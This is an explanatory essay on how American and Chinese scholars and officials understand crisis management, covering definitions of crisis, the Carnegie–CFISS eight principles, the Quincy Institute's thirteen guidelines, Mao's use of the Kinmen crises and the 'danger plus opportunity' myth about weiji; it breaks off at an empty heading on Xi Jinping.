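# How American and Chinese Ideas of Crisis Management Differ, and What That Means for a Crisis over AI

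## What is a crisis between states, and what does managing one mean?

Crisis management is how states handle confrontations in which war has become a real possibility. The United States and China have had several such confrontations since the 1950s, three of them over Taiwan, and scholars and former officials in both countries have compared how the two governments behaved. The comparison gained a new use in September 2026, when Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a line for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

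A common summary of the difference is that Beijing stands on principle and looks for advantage, while Washington wants procedures that calm things down. The research behind this summary supports some of it and disputes other parts. Wu (2008), in *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States*, largely agreed with it, writing that China puts sovereignty and national dignity first and places great value on symbolic gestures, whereas Americans take a utilitarian approach and want direct communication. But Wu also found that both governments make crises worse by pressing for concessions during them. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* (2026), a manual for American officials, contrasts Chinese leaders who look for someone to blame with Americans who look for a problem to solve. It also says that both militaries prize the initiative and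 both leaderships consider their own country blameless. Swaine, in *Understanding the Historical Record* (2006), concluded that Chinese and American analysts mean much the same thing by "crisis", and rejected the popular claim that the Chinese word includes the meaning "opportunity".

### The three elements of a crisis

*A Study of Crisis* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 1997) defines a state as in crisis when its top leaders perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond, and a raised probability of military hostilities. "Values" covers what other writers call important interests, such as territory or the survival of the government. A crisis can last for months, as long as leaders feel they must act before some point. It also doesn't have to come as a surprise. An earlier definition by the political scientist Charles Hermann required surprise, but Swaine points out that the event that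 sets off a crisis can result predictably from a long confrontation.

All of these conditions concern what leaders believe, so one government can be in a crisis while its adversary is not. *Crises in World Politics* (1982), an early study from the same research programme, calls this a single-actor case and gives the example of a 1955 dispute over Goa, which India triggered but only Portugal perceived as a crisis. The programme's current dataset, the International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16*, covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021. Researchers using an older version, which stopped at 1994, counted 109 one-sided crises and found that behaviour in them differed significantly from behaviour in two-sided ones.

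The United States and China have come close to this situation. Swaine counts the Taiwan confrontation of 1995–96 as a full crisis, but adds that many American officials apparently saw it as something less. Ross, in *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* (2000), called it the closest the two countries had come to a crisis since the early 1960s, which leaves open whether it was one. Classifying such cases is hard partly because nobody can say how likely war has to seem before a confrontation counts as a crisis. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, two other scholars of crisis, thought the threshold impossible to specify, so they required only that war seem likely enough to make leaders uncomfortably afraid.

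Swaine's own definition keeps the urgency and the important interests, but its third element is that each side's interests may suffer badly or advance greatly, with armed conflict among the possible outcomes. An American definition therefore includes the prospect of gain too. The Quincy Institute broadens the third element differently, to include major political and economic damage as well as war, so a bad enough trade dispute would qualify. A narrower definition is more useful for studying two nuclear powers. It defines a crisis as a confrontation in which leaders see important interests threatened, little time to respond and a heightened chance of armed conflict.

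Some Chinese analysts see crises a little differently, as ordinary products of a competitive world that are more intense than other episodes but not different in kind, and that often have domestic origins. Swaine doubts that many people in China hold this view or that it has much effect on how Beijing acts. In the confrontations he and his colleagues studied, both governments often felt urgency and treated each episode as out of the ordinary.

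A near crisis is a confrontation that, like a full crisis, involves threatened interests and time pressure, but has no realistic prospect of fighting. Iakhnis and James (2019), in *Near crises in world politics*, identified 86 of these between 1918 and 2015, including the eleven-day dispute of April 2001 that followed a collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island. The Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1958, when Chinese artillery blockaded the islands of Quemoy and Matsu, was a full crisis. A violent act triggered 22 per cent of near crises, compared with 46 per cent of full crises.

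The line between a near crisis and a full crisis can be hard to draw. Iakhnis and James ask whether leaders thought hostilities had become more likely. Swaine also asks whether there was a realistic chance of hostilities, which an observer can often judge only in hindsight. Leaders may fear a war that was never likely, or fail to notice a real risk of one. A near crisis can also do lasting damage to relations and make a full crisis more likely later.

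### The dilemma

Crisis management means acting during a crisis to protect one's interests while avoiding war. A government that avoids war by handing over everything the other side wants has not managed the crisis in this sense. Alexander George, an American political scientist whose work much of the later literature builds on, called the tension between protecting interests and avoiding escalation "the basic challenge" for policymakers (quoted in E-International Relations, an academic website). According to Swaine, officials have to show resolve without provoking the other side, and some willingness to compromise without looking so weak that they invite more pressure.

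Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, both claim an uninhabited reef. A Northland fishing boat sinks nearby in unclear circumstances, and Northland's government sends one frigate with orders to stop 100 kilometres short of the reef and wait. The government wants to show that it will protect its sailors, and it has no plans to go further.

Southland's leaders might think the frigate is leading a larger force. If they do, they believe they have perhaps a day before a landing, so they send submarines and put their aircraft on alert. Northland's leaders know they never planned a landing, so they see the submarines as plain aggression and send more ships.

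Or Southland's leaders might notice that the frigate stopped and reason that a government ready to fight for the reef would have come closer. They might then put thirty marines ashore that night.

Northland could try to prevent the alarmed reading by announcing that the frigate will come no nearer. That would reassure leaders who fear a landing, but leaders who want the reef would conclude that nobody is going to stop them. Warning that any landing means war would discourage leaders who want the reef, but it would frighten those who are already afraid. Northland's government does not know which kind of leaders it is dealing with. American commanders faced a milder version of this choice in 1996, Wu reports, when they argued against sending aircraft carriers through the Taiwan Strait because it would be needlessly provocative.

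Stress makes misreading more likely. George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, summarised research in which moderate stress improved people's performance, but severe stress harmed it and made their thinking more rigid and their view narrower. George warned that much of this evidence came from students doing simple laboratory tasks, so it applies only loosely to presidents and their advisers.

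### Signals, escalation and threats

The frigate is a signal, a statement or action meant to tell the other side what one intends or will not accept. George and Simons, in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994), stress that governments signal with both words and actions, and that the actions can strengthen or undercut the words. Even a small action can sometimes be an effective signal. In April 1961 President Kennedy hinted at military intervention in Laos by ordering the American "civilian advisers" there to put on their uniforms.

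For a signal to work, its recipients have to recognise it as one. Swaine therefore wants each government to know, before any crisis, who speaks with authority on the other side and what the other side's stock phrases mean. Governments also need to know which events are signals, because a ship may change course on an order from the capital or because of the weather.

Southland's submarines in the example are a case of escalation, which is a step that raises the intensity, scope or stakes of a confrontation. People often picture escalation as a ladder. HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, says crises also escalate by spreading to new places, lasting longer or moving into other domains, which could include trade or computer networks.

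The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, although the reef might suggest that leaders usually lose control of escalation. Leaders often hold back when the stakes are highest, as Washington did in 1962 after Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis. If the paper is right, the greater danger in a misread signal may be that leaders deliberately choose to fight because they are wrong about what the other side is about to do.

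Northland can threaten Southland to keep the marines from landing, which is deterrence, or to make them leave once they have landed, which is compellence, a term introduced by the American strategist Thomas Schelling. George disliked the term because it covers both a demand that an aggressor give back what it took and a demand that a victim hand something over. George and Simons call the first "coercive diplomacy" and the second "blackmail". Swaine instead reserves compellence for attempts to change the situation at the adversary's expense, and groups the reversal of an adversary's gains with deterrence.

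The wording of a threat matters less than its effect on the people being threatened. Swaine considers threats especially risky when they aim to compel, since leaders who cannot retreat without humiliation may take greater risks. George argues that asking for more makes the other side resist harder, and that the leaders of powerful states tend to forget how much a weaker opponent may care about the thing in dispute. American and Chinese leaders each tend to see their own country as the defender of the status quo, according to the Quincy Institute, so a threat that one government regards as deterrence can easily seem like compellence to the other.

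### Managing, preventing and settling

Suppose Northland and Southland get through the week without firing a shot. The ships go home and the marines leave, but both countries still claim the reef. The definition of crisis management doesn't require them to settle that dispute. To settle it, they would have to agree on who owns the reef or how to share it.

Crisis prevention means acting on the causes of a crisis before it starts. The action could be modest, such as a rule that warships keep 50 kilometres away from the reef, or large, such as Northland ending its patrols of those waters. Chinese officials often have the larger kind in mind, and they want American policy to change. The Quincy Institute reports that in official military talks, Chinese participants have resisted improving crisis management without also discussing the policies they blame for crises. The Americans accept that causes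 matter but do not want arguments over basic policy to hold up a discussion of procedures.

The Cold War offers some support to both. George observed in 1986 that Washington and Moscow had been better at managing crises that threatened war than at avoiding them. An American official could take this as evidence that management works between governments that agree on little. A Chinese official could answer that the superpowers kept having to risk war.

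### Hotlines and talks

Much of the preparation for a crisis is arranging ways to talk. A hotline is a standing link between two governments or their armed forces for urgent messages. Washington and Moscow set up the best-known one in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The Quincy Institute recommends a network, staffed 24 hours a day, between the US Pacific Command and the operations department of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It expects such links to help with dangerous encounters but not to resolve the political dispute. A hotline saves time, but someone with the authority to give a useful reply has to answer it.

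Governments also talk before anything has gone wrong. Track 1 means official talks between governments, and Track 2 means unofficial talks between scholars and former officials. Track 1.5 mixes the two. Nothing agreed in Track 2 talks binds anyone, so participants can test ideas and admit doubts. This makes Track 2 a good place to begin on a sensitive subject.

These meetings are also a main source of evidence about how Chinese leaders might behave. The Quincy Institute's manual is based largely on more than 15 years of dialogues and simulated crises with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. These participants know the system well, but a retired officer playing a president in a simulation does not have a president's career or country at stake, and may be calmer or bolder than the real president would be.

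### When a government wants to win

Scholars have drawn "rules of prudence" from past crises, and the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston condensed these rules into eight principles. They include keeping direct channels open, pursuing limited aims, escalating slowly and leaving the other side a way to back down. Swaine cautions that most or all of this advice may be entirely inappropriate for a government that wants to win the crisis, in the sense of making the other side back down unilaterally.

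In the reef dispute, for example, if Southland's leaders want above all to avoid a war, they should move slowly and give Northland time to respond to each step. If they care more about taking the reef, moving slowly gives Northland time to bring up more ships, so they may do better to land the marines at once and dare Northland to remove them. Such a fait accompli can succeed, but it is dangerous because it depends on a guess that the other side will not fight and leaves little chance to correct the guess. As George acknowledged, caution also has risks. A government that only ever accommodates its opponent may keep the peace but sacrifice its core interests, or encourage the opponent to push harder.

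The Quincy Institute's advice assumes that neither side is seeking armed conflict. A government that is not seeking one can still be determined to win the crisis, hoping that the other side will give way first. So when Beijing or Washington breaks one of the rules of prudence, its leaders may have a different understanding of crisis management, or they may understand the rules and think they can get more by ignoring them.

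## What did the joint US–Chinese projects agree on?

In a joint project, American and Chinese specialists agreed on eight principles for prudent behaviour in a crisis. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, ran the project with the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies (CFISS), a Beijing institute linked to the PLA, and both had accepted the principles by 2007. The two governments have still not adopted a list of this kind.

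### The Carnegie–CFISS project

The project's members reviewed the confrontations between the two countries, from the Korean War to the 2001 aircraft collision. *Managing Sino-American Crises* (Swaine, Zhang and Cohen, 2006) collects the results. Michael Swaine worked at Carnegie, Zhang Tuosheng directed research at CFISS, and Danielle Cohen had been a junior fellow at Carnegie. They recruited scholars, officials and people who had taken part in the confrontations.

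The Carnegie Endowment published the case studies in pairs, so that readers could compare an American and a Chinese account of the same events:

| Crisis | American chapter | Chinese chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Korean and Vietnam wars | Allen Whiting | Zhang Baijia |
| Three Taiwan Strait crises | Robert Suettinger | Niu Jun |
| Embassy bombing, 1999 | Kurt Campbell and Richard Weitz | Wu Baiyi |
| Aircraft collision, 2001 | Dennis Blair and David Bonfili | Zhang Tuosheng |

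American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia. Washington called the bombing a mistake, but many Chinese did not believe this. Some of the authors had helped to handle the events they wrote about. Blair commanded American forces in the Pacific at the time of the collision, and Campbell was a senior Pentagon official for Asia at the time of the bombing. They knew things an outside historian would not, but they also had their own decisions to defend.

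At a meeting in Beijing in February 2004, one participant said that during the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96 every senior American security official except the defence secretary, William Perry, had been preoccupied with other matters. Several Chinese participants described coordinating groups that Beijing had set up since the embassy bombing.

The American and Chinese participants disagreed about the PLA. Swaine reports that foreign observers commonly consider Chinese military intelligence unusually secretive, which could distort what civilian leaders learn in a crisis. Some foreign experts think this happened in 2001. The Chinese participants completely rejected both claims, and several also maintained that the Communist Party keeps total control of the armed forces during a crisis. Some of the Americans said that in 1995–96 China's leaders had apparently approved a military plan for exercises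 and missile firings and never looked at it again as the crisis developed.

The partners could not fully agree on a summary of their book either. The 2007 Chinese edition replaces Swaine's introduction and conclusion with an article that uses parts of both. Swaine accepted the article's main points but not all of it. The American edition carries a notice that Zhang and CFISS do not necessarily endorse everything in Swaine's two chapters.

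### Where the eight principles came from

The principles were easier to agree on, probably because most came from one body of work. During the Cold War, American scholars had drawn up rules for handling crises, mainly with the Soviet Union in mind. Johnston (2016), in *The Evolution of Interstate Security Crisis-Management Theory and Practice in China*, traces how these rules reached Beijing.

Hu Ping, a senior colonel in the PLA's General Staff Department, did the most to bring American ideas of crisis management to China. In a study sponsored by CFISS, Hu compiled a list of dos and don'ts, mostly from American writing. The study was published as a book in 1993, though Johnston dates it to 1992 in one place. Some people in the PLA complained that Hu's work was too "Western" and did not have enough China in it, but Chinese scholars continued to cite it.

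In 2003 a team at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank with ties to civilian intelligence, reduced Hu's list to six principles. Leaders should seek a peaceful resolution without thinking of punishing the other side, set limited and realistic goals, restrain themselves, keep communicating, handle separate issues separately, and avoid assuming that one side can gain only what the other loses.

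The members of the Carnegie–CFISS project then worked out the longer list of eight. Swaine credits it to Johnston, but Johnston, who had been in the project from the start, says it derives mainly from Hu's book. Both can be right, since Hu had taken most of the material from American authors. Unlike the list of six, the list of eight includes advice on the pace of military moves, on ultimatums and on unintended consequences. It has no direct counterpart to the Chinese team's advice against punishing the other side.

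Chinese specialists read the American rules and found them sensible enough to teach. The agreement is therefore some evidence that Chinese and American strategists think alike about crises, but weaker evidence than if they had arrived at the same rules separately. Johnston finds the principles, or variants of them, cited routinely in Chinese writing on crises. The 2015 edition of *Science of Strategy*, from the PLA's National Defense University, adopts Brecher and Wilkenfeld's definition of a crisis.

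Johnston also concluded, from interviews in Beijing in 2011, that the project had helped to spread the principles inside China's national-security bureaucracies. He was judging a project he belonged to, in research that Carnegie sponsored. But from the Chinese side, Zhang Tuosheng's *Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises* (2011) makes a similar, more modest claim. It says that government departments highly valued the work of Chinese strategic researchers, and that this work supplemented and refined China's principles.

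In Zhang's account, though, those principles first came from Mao Zedong's generation. They include the maxim "just, advantageous, restrained" (*youli, youli, youjie*), meaning that the Party should have a just cause, fight where it can gain and stop in time. Later leaders added others, such as seeking UN Security Council authorisation before using force, except in self-defence. So a Chinese official who has learned the eight principles has probably learned them alongside older Chinese ones.

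Some Chinese writers add two rules to the borrowed list. One is to keep a crisis between the parties directly involved, because outsiders bring their own interests and reduce everyone's freedom to act. The other is to respect international law. Two specialists at the National Defense University qualify this by putting the national interest above the law, but they warn that blatant violations leave a state isolated and with fewer options.

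### What the principles ask of leaders

The wording varies a little from one version to another. This is the list as Swaine gave it in 2006, with what each principle demands in practice:

1. Keep direct channels open and send clear, specific signals. Leaders have to control who speaks for the government, so that the other side hears one message. They should also make several specific demands instead of a few vague ones. The opponent can then accept some and refuse others, and the result may look like a compromise.
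2. Pursue limited goals by limited means. Leaders have to give up the larger prize, and this is hardest when the crisis seems to offer one.
3. Keep military options flexible and under civilian control, escalate slowly, and answer the other side's moves in kind. Leaders need to know what their forces are doing, and they have to leave the other side enough time between moves to work out a sensible reply. Fixed plans and an offensive military doctrine make this difficult.
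4. Avoid ideological positions that leave no room to bargain. Leaders who tell the public that a dispute is a matter of right and wrong may find that they can't compromise later without looking weak or even treacherous. Scholars call this the commitment trap.
5. Exercise restraint, and leave some provocations unanswered. Waiting gives leaders a chance to see what strategy the opponent is following. It is harder for leaders who do not tolerate disagreement, or who think their chance to act is slipping away.
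6. Avoid extreme pressure, ultimatums and threats to the other side's core values, and leave it a way to back down without humiliation. Leaders have to hold back pressure they could apply, because a desperate opponent may strike first.
7. Divide large disputes into smaller ones. Leaders should settle what they can, since small agreements build trust and give both sides something to trade.
8. Think ahead about unintended consequences. Leaders have to work through several rounds of move and reply while under great pressure. Hard-liners tend to do this badly. When the opponent behaves well they credit their own toughness, and when it behaves badly they blame its character.

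Some of this advice conflicts. Suppose Southland sends submarines in the reef dispute. Northland's leaders could follow the principle of answering in kind and send their own, or follow the principle of restraint and do nothing. They would still have to judge whether Southland would take restraint for weakness.

### Wu Xinbo's study of three crises

The eight principles describe how leaders ought to behave. Wu Xinbo, a Chinese scholar of relations with the United States, studied what the two governments did in the Taiwan confrontation of 1996, the embassy bombing and the 2001 collision. Wu did this in 2006–07, during almost a year as a fellow at the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress funds. For each case, Wu identified the most prominent issue and drew lessons from what each government did well or badly. Wu left out the crises of the 1950s and 1960s, when each government saw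 the other as a key antagonist and war was much more likely.

Wu interviewed a senior PLA officer, a senior Chinese diplomat and an American analyst, among others. But much of the history comes from the Carnegie–CFISS book and the 2003 study by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. Wu's findings are therefore a Chinese scholar's reading of largely the same evidence, and only partly an independent check on it.

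Wu found that both governments face domestic pressure, from an increasingly nationalist public in China and from Congress and the media in the United States. Both also press for concessions. After the embassy bombing, Beijing postponed high-level military contacts and suspended talks on human rights. During the 2001 dispute, Washington told its officials to stop meeting Chinese officials socially. Wu adds that neither government would have had any leverage without such steps. The principle against extreme pressure does not define how much pressure is extreme, and leaders who have seen mild pressure work may be tempted to apply more.

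Wu's list of Chinese traits begins with Beijing's wish to establish who is at fault before it works out how to manage the crisis. Besides the concern for sovereignty, dignity and symbolic gestures, Wu lists a habit of setting a firm principle and then being flexible about what will satisfy it. The remaining traits are about organisation. Beijing responded slowly in 1999 and 2001, partly because information arrived late and partly because it had no standing body for crises and had to improvise one each time. The Foreign Ministry also speaks for China, even though it may not know everything the PLA is doing.

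Besides taking a utilitarian approach and preferring direct communication, the Americans in Wu's account show little sensitivity to how the Chinese will react and some skill at recruiting allies. The United States also has more experience of crises than China and better institutions for handling them, but those institutions did not always work well together. In 1999, for example, Pentagon officials were reluctant to share what they knew about the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with other departments.

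None of Wu's three cases led to fighting, and Swaine classes two as near crises, so the list may be a poor guide to how the two governments would behave if their leaders thought war was close. Parts of it may also be out of date. The Quincy Institute thinks decision-making in Beijing has probably become somewhat quicker and better coordinated under Xi Jinping, although problems are likely to remain.

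### From case studies to simulations

The United States and China have had few crises, and Beijing treats the recent ones as too sensitive for open research. Simulations, in which players act as leaders in an invented emergency, offer another kind of evidence. The 2026 manual draws on a long series of simulations and discussions with CFISS. Swaine, who later moved to the Quincy Institute, and Johnston, a professor at Harvard, led the American side. US Pacific Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, paid for the series.

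This method can bring out assumptions that officials rarely write down. In scenarios where an American aircraft goes down in waters that China claims, Chinese players have been willing to let foreign countries search for the crew, which they regard as a humanitarian matter, but not recover the aircraft, which they regard as a matter of sovereignty. An American commander who thought of search and recovery as one operation could easily provoke a confrontation without meaning to.

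Chinese players have also proposed ground rules at the start of a simulated crisis: neither side should seek to benefit at the other's expense, each should give full information and notice before it acts, and nobody should make lasting changes on the ground. The Quincy Institute admits that some may see this as an unrealistic attempt to manipulate the United States, but it considers the rules compatible with its own guidelines and thinks the ban on lasting changes in particular could restrain both sides. In the reef dispute, that ban would prevent Southland's marines from staying.

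The discussions also produced more practical proposals. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* (2024) describes a procedure for military accidents at sea or in the air, under which the two sides would tell each other the time, the place, what happened and how many people were hurt. It also proposes a crisis manual for both governments, with a glossary of each side's warning phrases that shows how serious a threat each one signals. Participants in the unofficial talks liked the idea.

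### From eight principles to thirteen guidelines

Seven of the thirteen guidelines in the Quincy Institute's 2026 manual restate the eight principles, with the advice on limited goals and the advice against ultimatums combined into one. The manual still advises leaders to answer moves in kind where possible, but now adds that they should not do so mechanically. This fits its finding that Chinese leaders have tended to respond tit for tat rather rigidly, which usually avoids major provocations but can make a crisis hard to calm. The manual omits the 2006 reference to civilian control.

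The other six guidelines are new. Leaders should watch for groupthink, the tendency of a small, close-knit team under time pressure to stop questioning its own view. They should reply promptly when the other side makes contact, and not assume that silence is hostile. They should recognise that it is hard to show a sincere wish for peace and a readiness to escalate at the same time.

They should also know which historical events, political occasions and names are sensitive in the other country, and that both sides will be more willing to take large risks when a fast offensive move brings a military advantage. For instance, China might attack American forces first, or the United States and Taiwan might appear to be preparing a strike on the Chinese mainland. Neither government should assume that its limits are clear to the other, or that either has the stronger will.

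Almost any two states with a dispute could use the original eight principles. Several of the additions are more specific to the United States and China, and come from watching the two sides misread each other. For example, the warning about silence draws on the crises of 1999 and 2001, when American leaders tended to take Beijing's failure to reply as hostility or deliberate obstruction, although the Chinese leadership had probably not yet agreed on what to say.

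### What the governments have accepted

It is not clear whether the Chinese participants have accepted all thirteen guidelines. The Quincy Institute reports in one passage that participants in the unofficial talks have already agreed on them, but in another it recommends discussing them with Chinese counterparts, beginning in unofficial talks. American and Chinese defence officials have raised many of the guidelines in their Crisis Communication Working Group but have reached no final agreement. Even agreed guidelines might not be binding, since the Quincy Institute proposed in 2024 that they be entirely voluntary.

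The two governments' existing agreements are narrower. They cover consultations on safety at sea, a telephone link between the defence ministries, notice of major military activities, and rules for how ships and aircraft behave when they meet. These measures may prevent a collision, but they offer a president much less help in deciding what to do after one.

Even if the governments adopted the guidelines, they could still disagree about when each one applies. One guideline, for example, advises answering moves in kind. According to the Quincy Institute, Chinese leaders have at times treated defensive American preparations, such as putting forces on alert, as an escalation that justified a response. The Americans who ordered the alert as a precaution would see China's response as the first escalation and might respond to it, so each government could believe it was only answering the other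 in kind.

The rule against threatening core values raises a similar problem, especially over Taiwan. Beijing sees Taiwan as a matter of sovereignty, while Washington sees the credibility of its alliances at stake, so a step one government takes to protect its own core value can threaten the other's. Some Chinese military writers also hold that the ordinary principles of crisis management no longer apply once China's core interests are in danger.

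Armed forces also have reasons to dislike the principles. Johnston finds considerable tension between the principles and how the PLA plans to operate. Most militaries probably face a similar tension, Johnston thinks, because managing a crisis means accepting a less than ideal outcome when the stakes are high. China's crisis specialists understand this, in Johnston's view, and have often recommended the principles in their writings. But they do not command the PLA or sit on the Politburo, and Johnston thinks the result will depend on whether the PLA's commanders and the Politburo's members can be persuaded.

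## Does Beijing see a crisis as an opportunity?

American politicians have long said that the Chinese word for crisis, *weiji*, means "danger" plus "opportunity". John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon both used the line. Condoleezza Rice repeated it as secretary of state when she spoke in Riyadh about the troubles of the Middle East. According to Pinyin Info, a website on the Chinese language, she added, "We'll try to maximize the opportunity."

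If Chinese leaders saw crises as opportunities, Washington would have to expect Beijing to look for gains whenever trouble broke out. The claim about the Chinese word for "crisis" is wrong, but some Chinese leaders have used crises for gain, and the evidence for that doesn't depend on the word's meaning.

### What *ji* means

The first syllable of *weiji*, the Chinese word for "crisis", means "danger". The second, *ji*, has many meanings, including "machine" in *feiji* ("aeroplane"), but it does not mean "opportunity" on its own. Victor Mair, a professor of Chinese at the University of Pennsylvania, explains in *"Crisis" Does NOT Equal "Danger" Plus "Opportunity"* that the *ji* in *weiji* means something like a crucial point, when something begins or changes. The word for "opportunity" is *jihui*, which adds *hui* ("occasion").

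Chinese writers used *weiji* as early as the third century AD, when it meant a latent danger. It came to mean "crisis" in the Western sense only around 1900, almost certainly through Japanese. Mair points out that the Western word supports a hopeful reading better, because in Greek medicine a crisis was the point at which a patient took a turn for better or worse.

Swaine rejects the popular claim for a similar reason. To most Chinese, a *weiji* is a dangerous moment that calls for caution. Chinese and American scholars both see a crisis mainly as a threat to core interests, and accept that it sometimes also offers a chance to gain. Johnston explains *ji* as the decisive point between life and death, and cites Chinese crisis specialists who understand it that way.

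Johnston also notes that some Chinese specialists accept a weaker reading, in which *weiji* means danger plus "turning point" (*zhuanji*). On this reading, a crisis can have a good outcome. The 2003 study by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations observed, for example, that the 2001 aircraft collision led Washington and Beijing to improve their relations. Neither government had wanted the collision, and recognizing that some good came of it is very different from treating a crisis as something to exploit.

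A 2004 edited book from the PLA's National Defense University argued that a crisis does include opportunity (*jihui*). It based this on dialectics, the Marxist method of looking for opposites within the same thing. Johnston thinks only a minority of China's security specialists agree.

We can infer little from this about what a government will do. Leaders can exploit a crisis whatever language they speak, even if they think of crises only as dangers.

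### Mao and the shelling of Kinmen

The main reason to think Beijing may see a crisis as an opportunity is how Mao Zedong used crises. Swaine reports that many analysts argue Mao and other early leaders of the People's Republic often saw crises as a way to achieve foreign policy aims. These leaders used crises to rally potential allies, find out what an adversary intended, cause trouble between an adversary and its friends, and weaken its will. They also used crises to deter or compel, hoping to change the military and political situation in China's favour.

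The best example is Kinmen (also known as Quemoy), an island a few kilometres off the mainland. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists still held it after they fled to Taiwan, and Chinese artillery shelled it in two crises. Zhang Tuosheng, the CFISS research director, sets out Beijing's aims in *Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises*.

In the first crisis, from August 1954 to May 1955, China's leaders wanted to take the islands off Zhejiang province, stop Nationalist raids on the coast, and keep Washington from signing a military alliance with Taiwan. The PLA took the islands, but Washington and Taipei signed their treaty in December 1954.

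In the second crisis, from August to October 1958, Beijing again wanted to hit back at Nationalist raids. It also hoped for a chance to seize the islands off Fujian province, including Kinmen, and wanted to learn how far the new treaty reached. The text of a treaty does not always show which small islands an ally will fight for, and shelling one is a dangerous way to find out.

Washington sent large forces to the area both times and publicly threatened to use nuclear weapons. Mao's government kept up its attacks on the Nationalists while trying to avoid a direct clash with the Americans. In Zhang's account, China's leaders had learned by the end that the United States would defend Taiwan itself, but that it did not support Nationalist raids from the coastal islands and did not want to be drawn into a fight over those islands.

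Mao had started the crisis partly to capture Kinmen and Matsu, which lies farther up the Fujian coast, but he then dropped the plan and came to prefer that the Nationalists keep the islands. Zhang says he dropped it to oppose an American attempt to create "two Chinas". Taiwan was harder to treat as a separate country while the Nationalists held islands so close to the mainland.

Mao also talked openly about the benefits of tension. In *Speech, Mao Zedong at the Fifteenth Meeting of the Supreme State Council* (1958), given to senior officials that September while the shelling was under way, he described Kinmen as a noose around America's neck. He said Taiwan was a noose too, but a more distant one, and that Washington had brought its head closer by extending its protection to Kinmen. Three days later he called every American military base abroad a noose as well.

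Mao also had a domestic use for the crisis. He told the officials that a tense situation had its disadvantages, but that it "can mobilize the population" and so help the Great Leap Forward, his campaign to transform China's economy very quickly.

These speeches are unusually direct evidence, but Mao gave them after the shelling had begun, to an audience he wanted to encourage, and he may have been making the best of a risky decision. He also admitted that China was afraid of war. He said the question was who feared it more, and he guessed that John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, did.

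Many Chinese observers describe these episodes as defensive. They see most of China's territorial crises since 1949 as preventive deterrence, meant to stop others from eroding the status quo that China's leaders had accepted that year. This explanation fits the aim of stopping Nationalist raids better than the aim of seizing islands. A government can feel threatened and see an opening at the same time, as Mao seems to have done in 1958.

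### The reply from Chinese scholars

Many Chinese scholars accept that Mao used crises but say that his successors do not. In their view, China's leaders changed their approach during the economic reforms that began in the late 1970s, and especially after the Cold War. The leaders came to believe that crises disrupt their plans at home and abroad and offer little or no chance of gain, and thought it better to avoid them or end them early. Swaine agrees, at least about the 1990s. He finds that China generally reacted to events in that decade and made limited and mostly flexible demands.

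Zhang's count supports them. He lists ten military conflicts and wars that China entered or was drawn into during the Cold War. China chose military confrontation outright in five and combined fighting with efforts to manage the crisis in the other five. He finds none between 1991 and 2011, when he published the article. Even the confrontation over Taiwan in 1995–96 ended without fighting.

A count of wars does not fully answer the question, though, because a government can gain from a crisis without going to war. In 1995, for example, China built structures on Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claimed. Zhang calls them shelters for fishermen, while Manila called them military facilities. Manila sent more forces to the area, and Beijing eventually calmed the dispute by offering talks based on international law. But China had moved first, and it kept the reef. Zhang correctly counts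 the episode as a crisis brought under control, but a Filipino official might reasonably count it as a successful seizure of territory.

The reply is also dated, since Swaine was writing in 2006 and Zhang in 2011, before Xi Jinping took over the Party leadership in late 2012. Zhang credits the change largely to circumstances, including better relations with China's neighbours, the absence of any major direct military threat and a leadership absorbed in modernising the country. If China's caution came from those conditions, it could weaken as they do. On the other hand, China now has far more trade and wealth to lose in a war than it had in 1958.

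### Flexibility and advantage

Some Chinese texts from the reform era still tell leaders to look for gains in a crisis. Johnston connects these texts with *quanbian*, an old idea in Chinese strategic thought that he translates as "absolute flexibility". It means weighing a situation and responding to changes that offer an advantage. Any limits on acceptable actions come mainly from politics, not moral rules.

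Yu Qiaohua, a crisis specialist at the National Defense University, wrote in a 2008 book that one of a leader's tasks in a crisis is to discover and exploit any advantages it might bring. This requires leaders to keep looking for links between what they could gain on one issue and what they could gain on another. The book also draws on Chinese dictionaries to define a crisis as a hidden danger and a moment of serious difficulty, and Yu evidently sees no contradiction between the two ideas.

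Whether this makes a crisis more dangerous depends on when the search for advantage stops. Suppose Southland has landed its marines on the disputed reef and its leaders notice that Northland also wants to renew a fishing agreement. If they know early which fishing terms they would accept in return for withdrawing, the two sides could settle within days. But if they keep adding demands, such as an apology and then a share of the seabed, Northland would get nothing for its patience and might send its ships after all.

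Johnston finds that some Chinese specialists seem to recognise the benefit of linking issues but do not say very clearly how to avoid holding out for too much. A partial exception is Gu Dexin, also of the National Defense University, who wrote in 1995 that a crisis is more stable if each side lets the other gain something. The advice to seek gains by linking issues is also hard to reconcile with the 2003 Chinese list of principles, which tells leaders to handle separate issues separately.

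Some of this flexibility is about prevention rather than gain. An analyst in the PLA's General Staff Department argued that it lets leaders use small crises to prevent larger ones, and larger crises to prevent war. This is close to the view of some Chinese strategists that controlled force can be part of managing a crisis.

Mao's point about mobilising people has modern parallels too. The 2004 book that found *jihui* in crises also suggests that a foreign crisis can strengthen the government's legitimacy and make the public less tolerant of separatism. But other Chinese specialists want leaders to keep a foreign dispute from becoming a social crisis at home, because an angry or frightened public would leave them with fewer options.

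Zhang's article urges China to combine crisis management with conflict resolution and "opportunity management". The last term means that governments should cooperate wherever their interests overlap, even while they disagree elsewhere, which is almost the opposite of trying to profit from crises. Zhang also warns against being quick to suspend important cooperation as a way of settling a dispute. Beijing had done something like that in 2010, when it halted exchanges with Japan at vice-ministerial level and above after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat.

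### How Xi Jinping uses the idea

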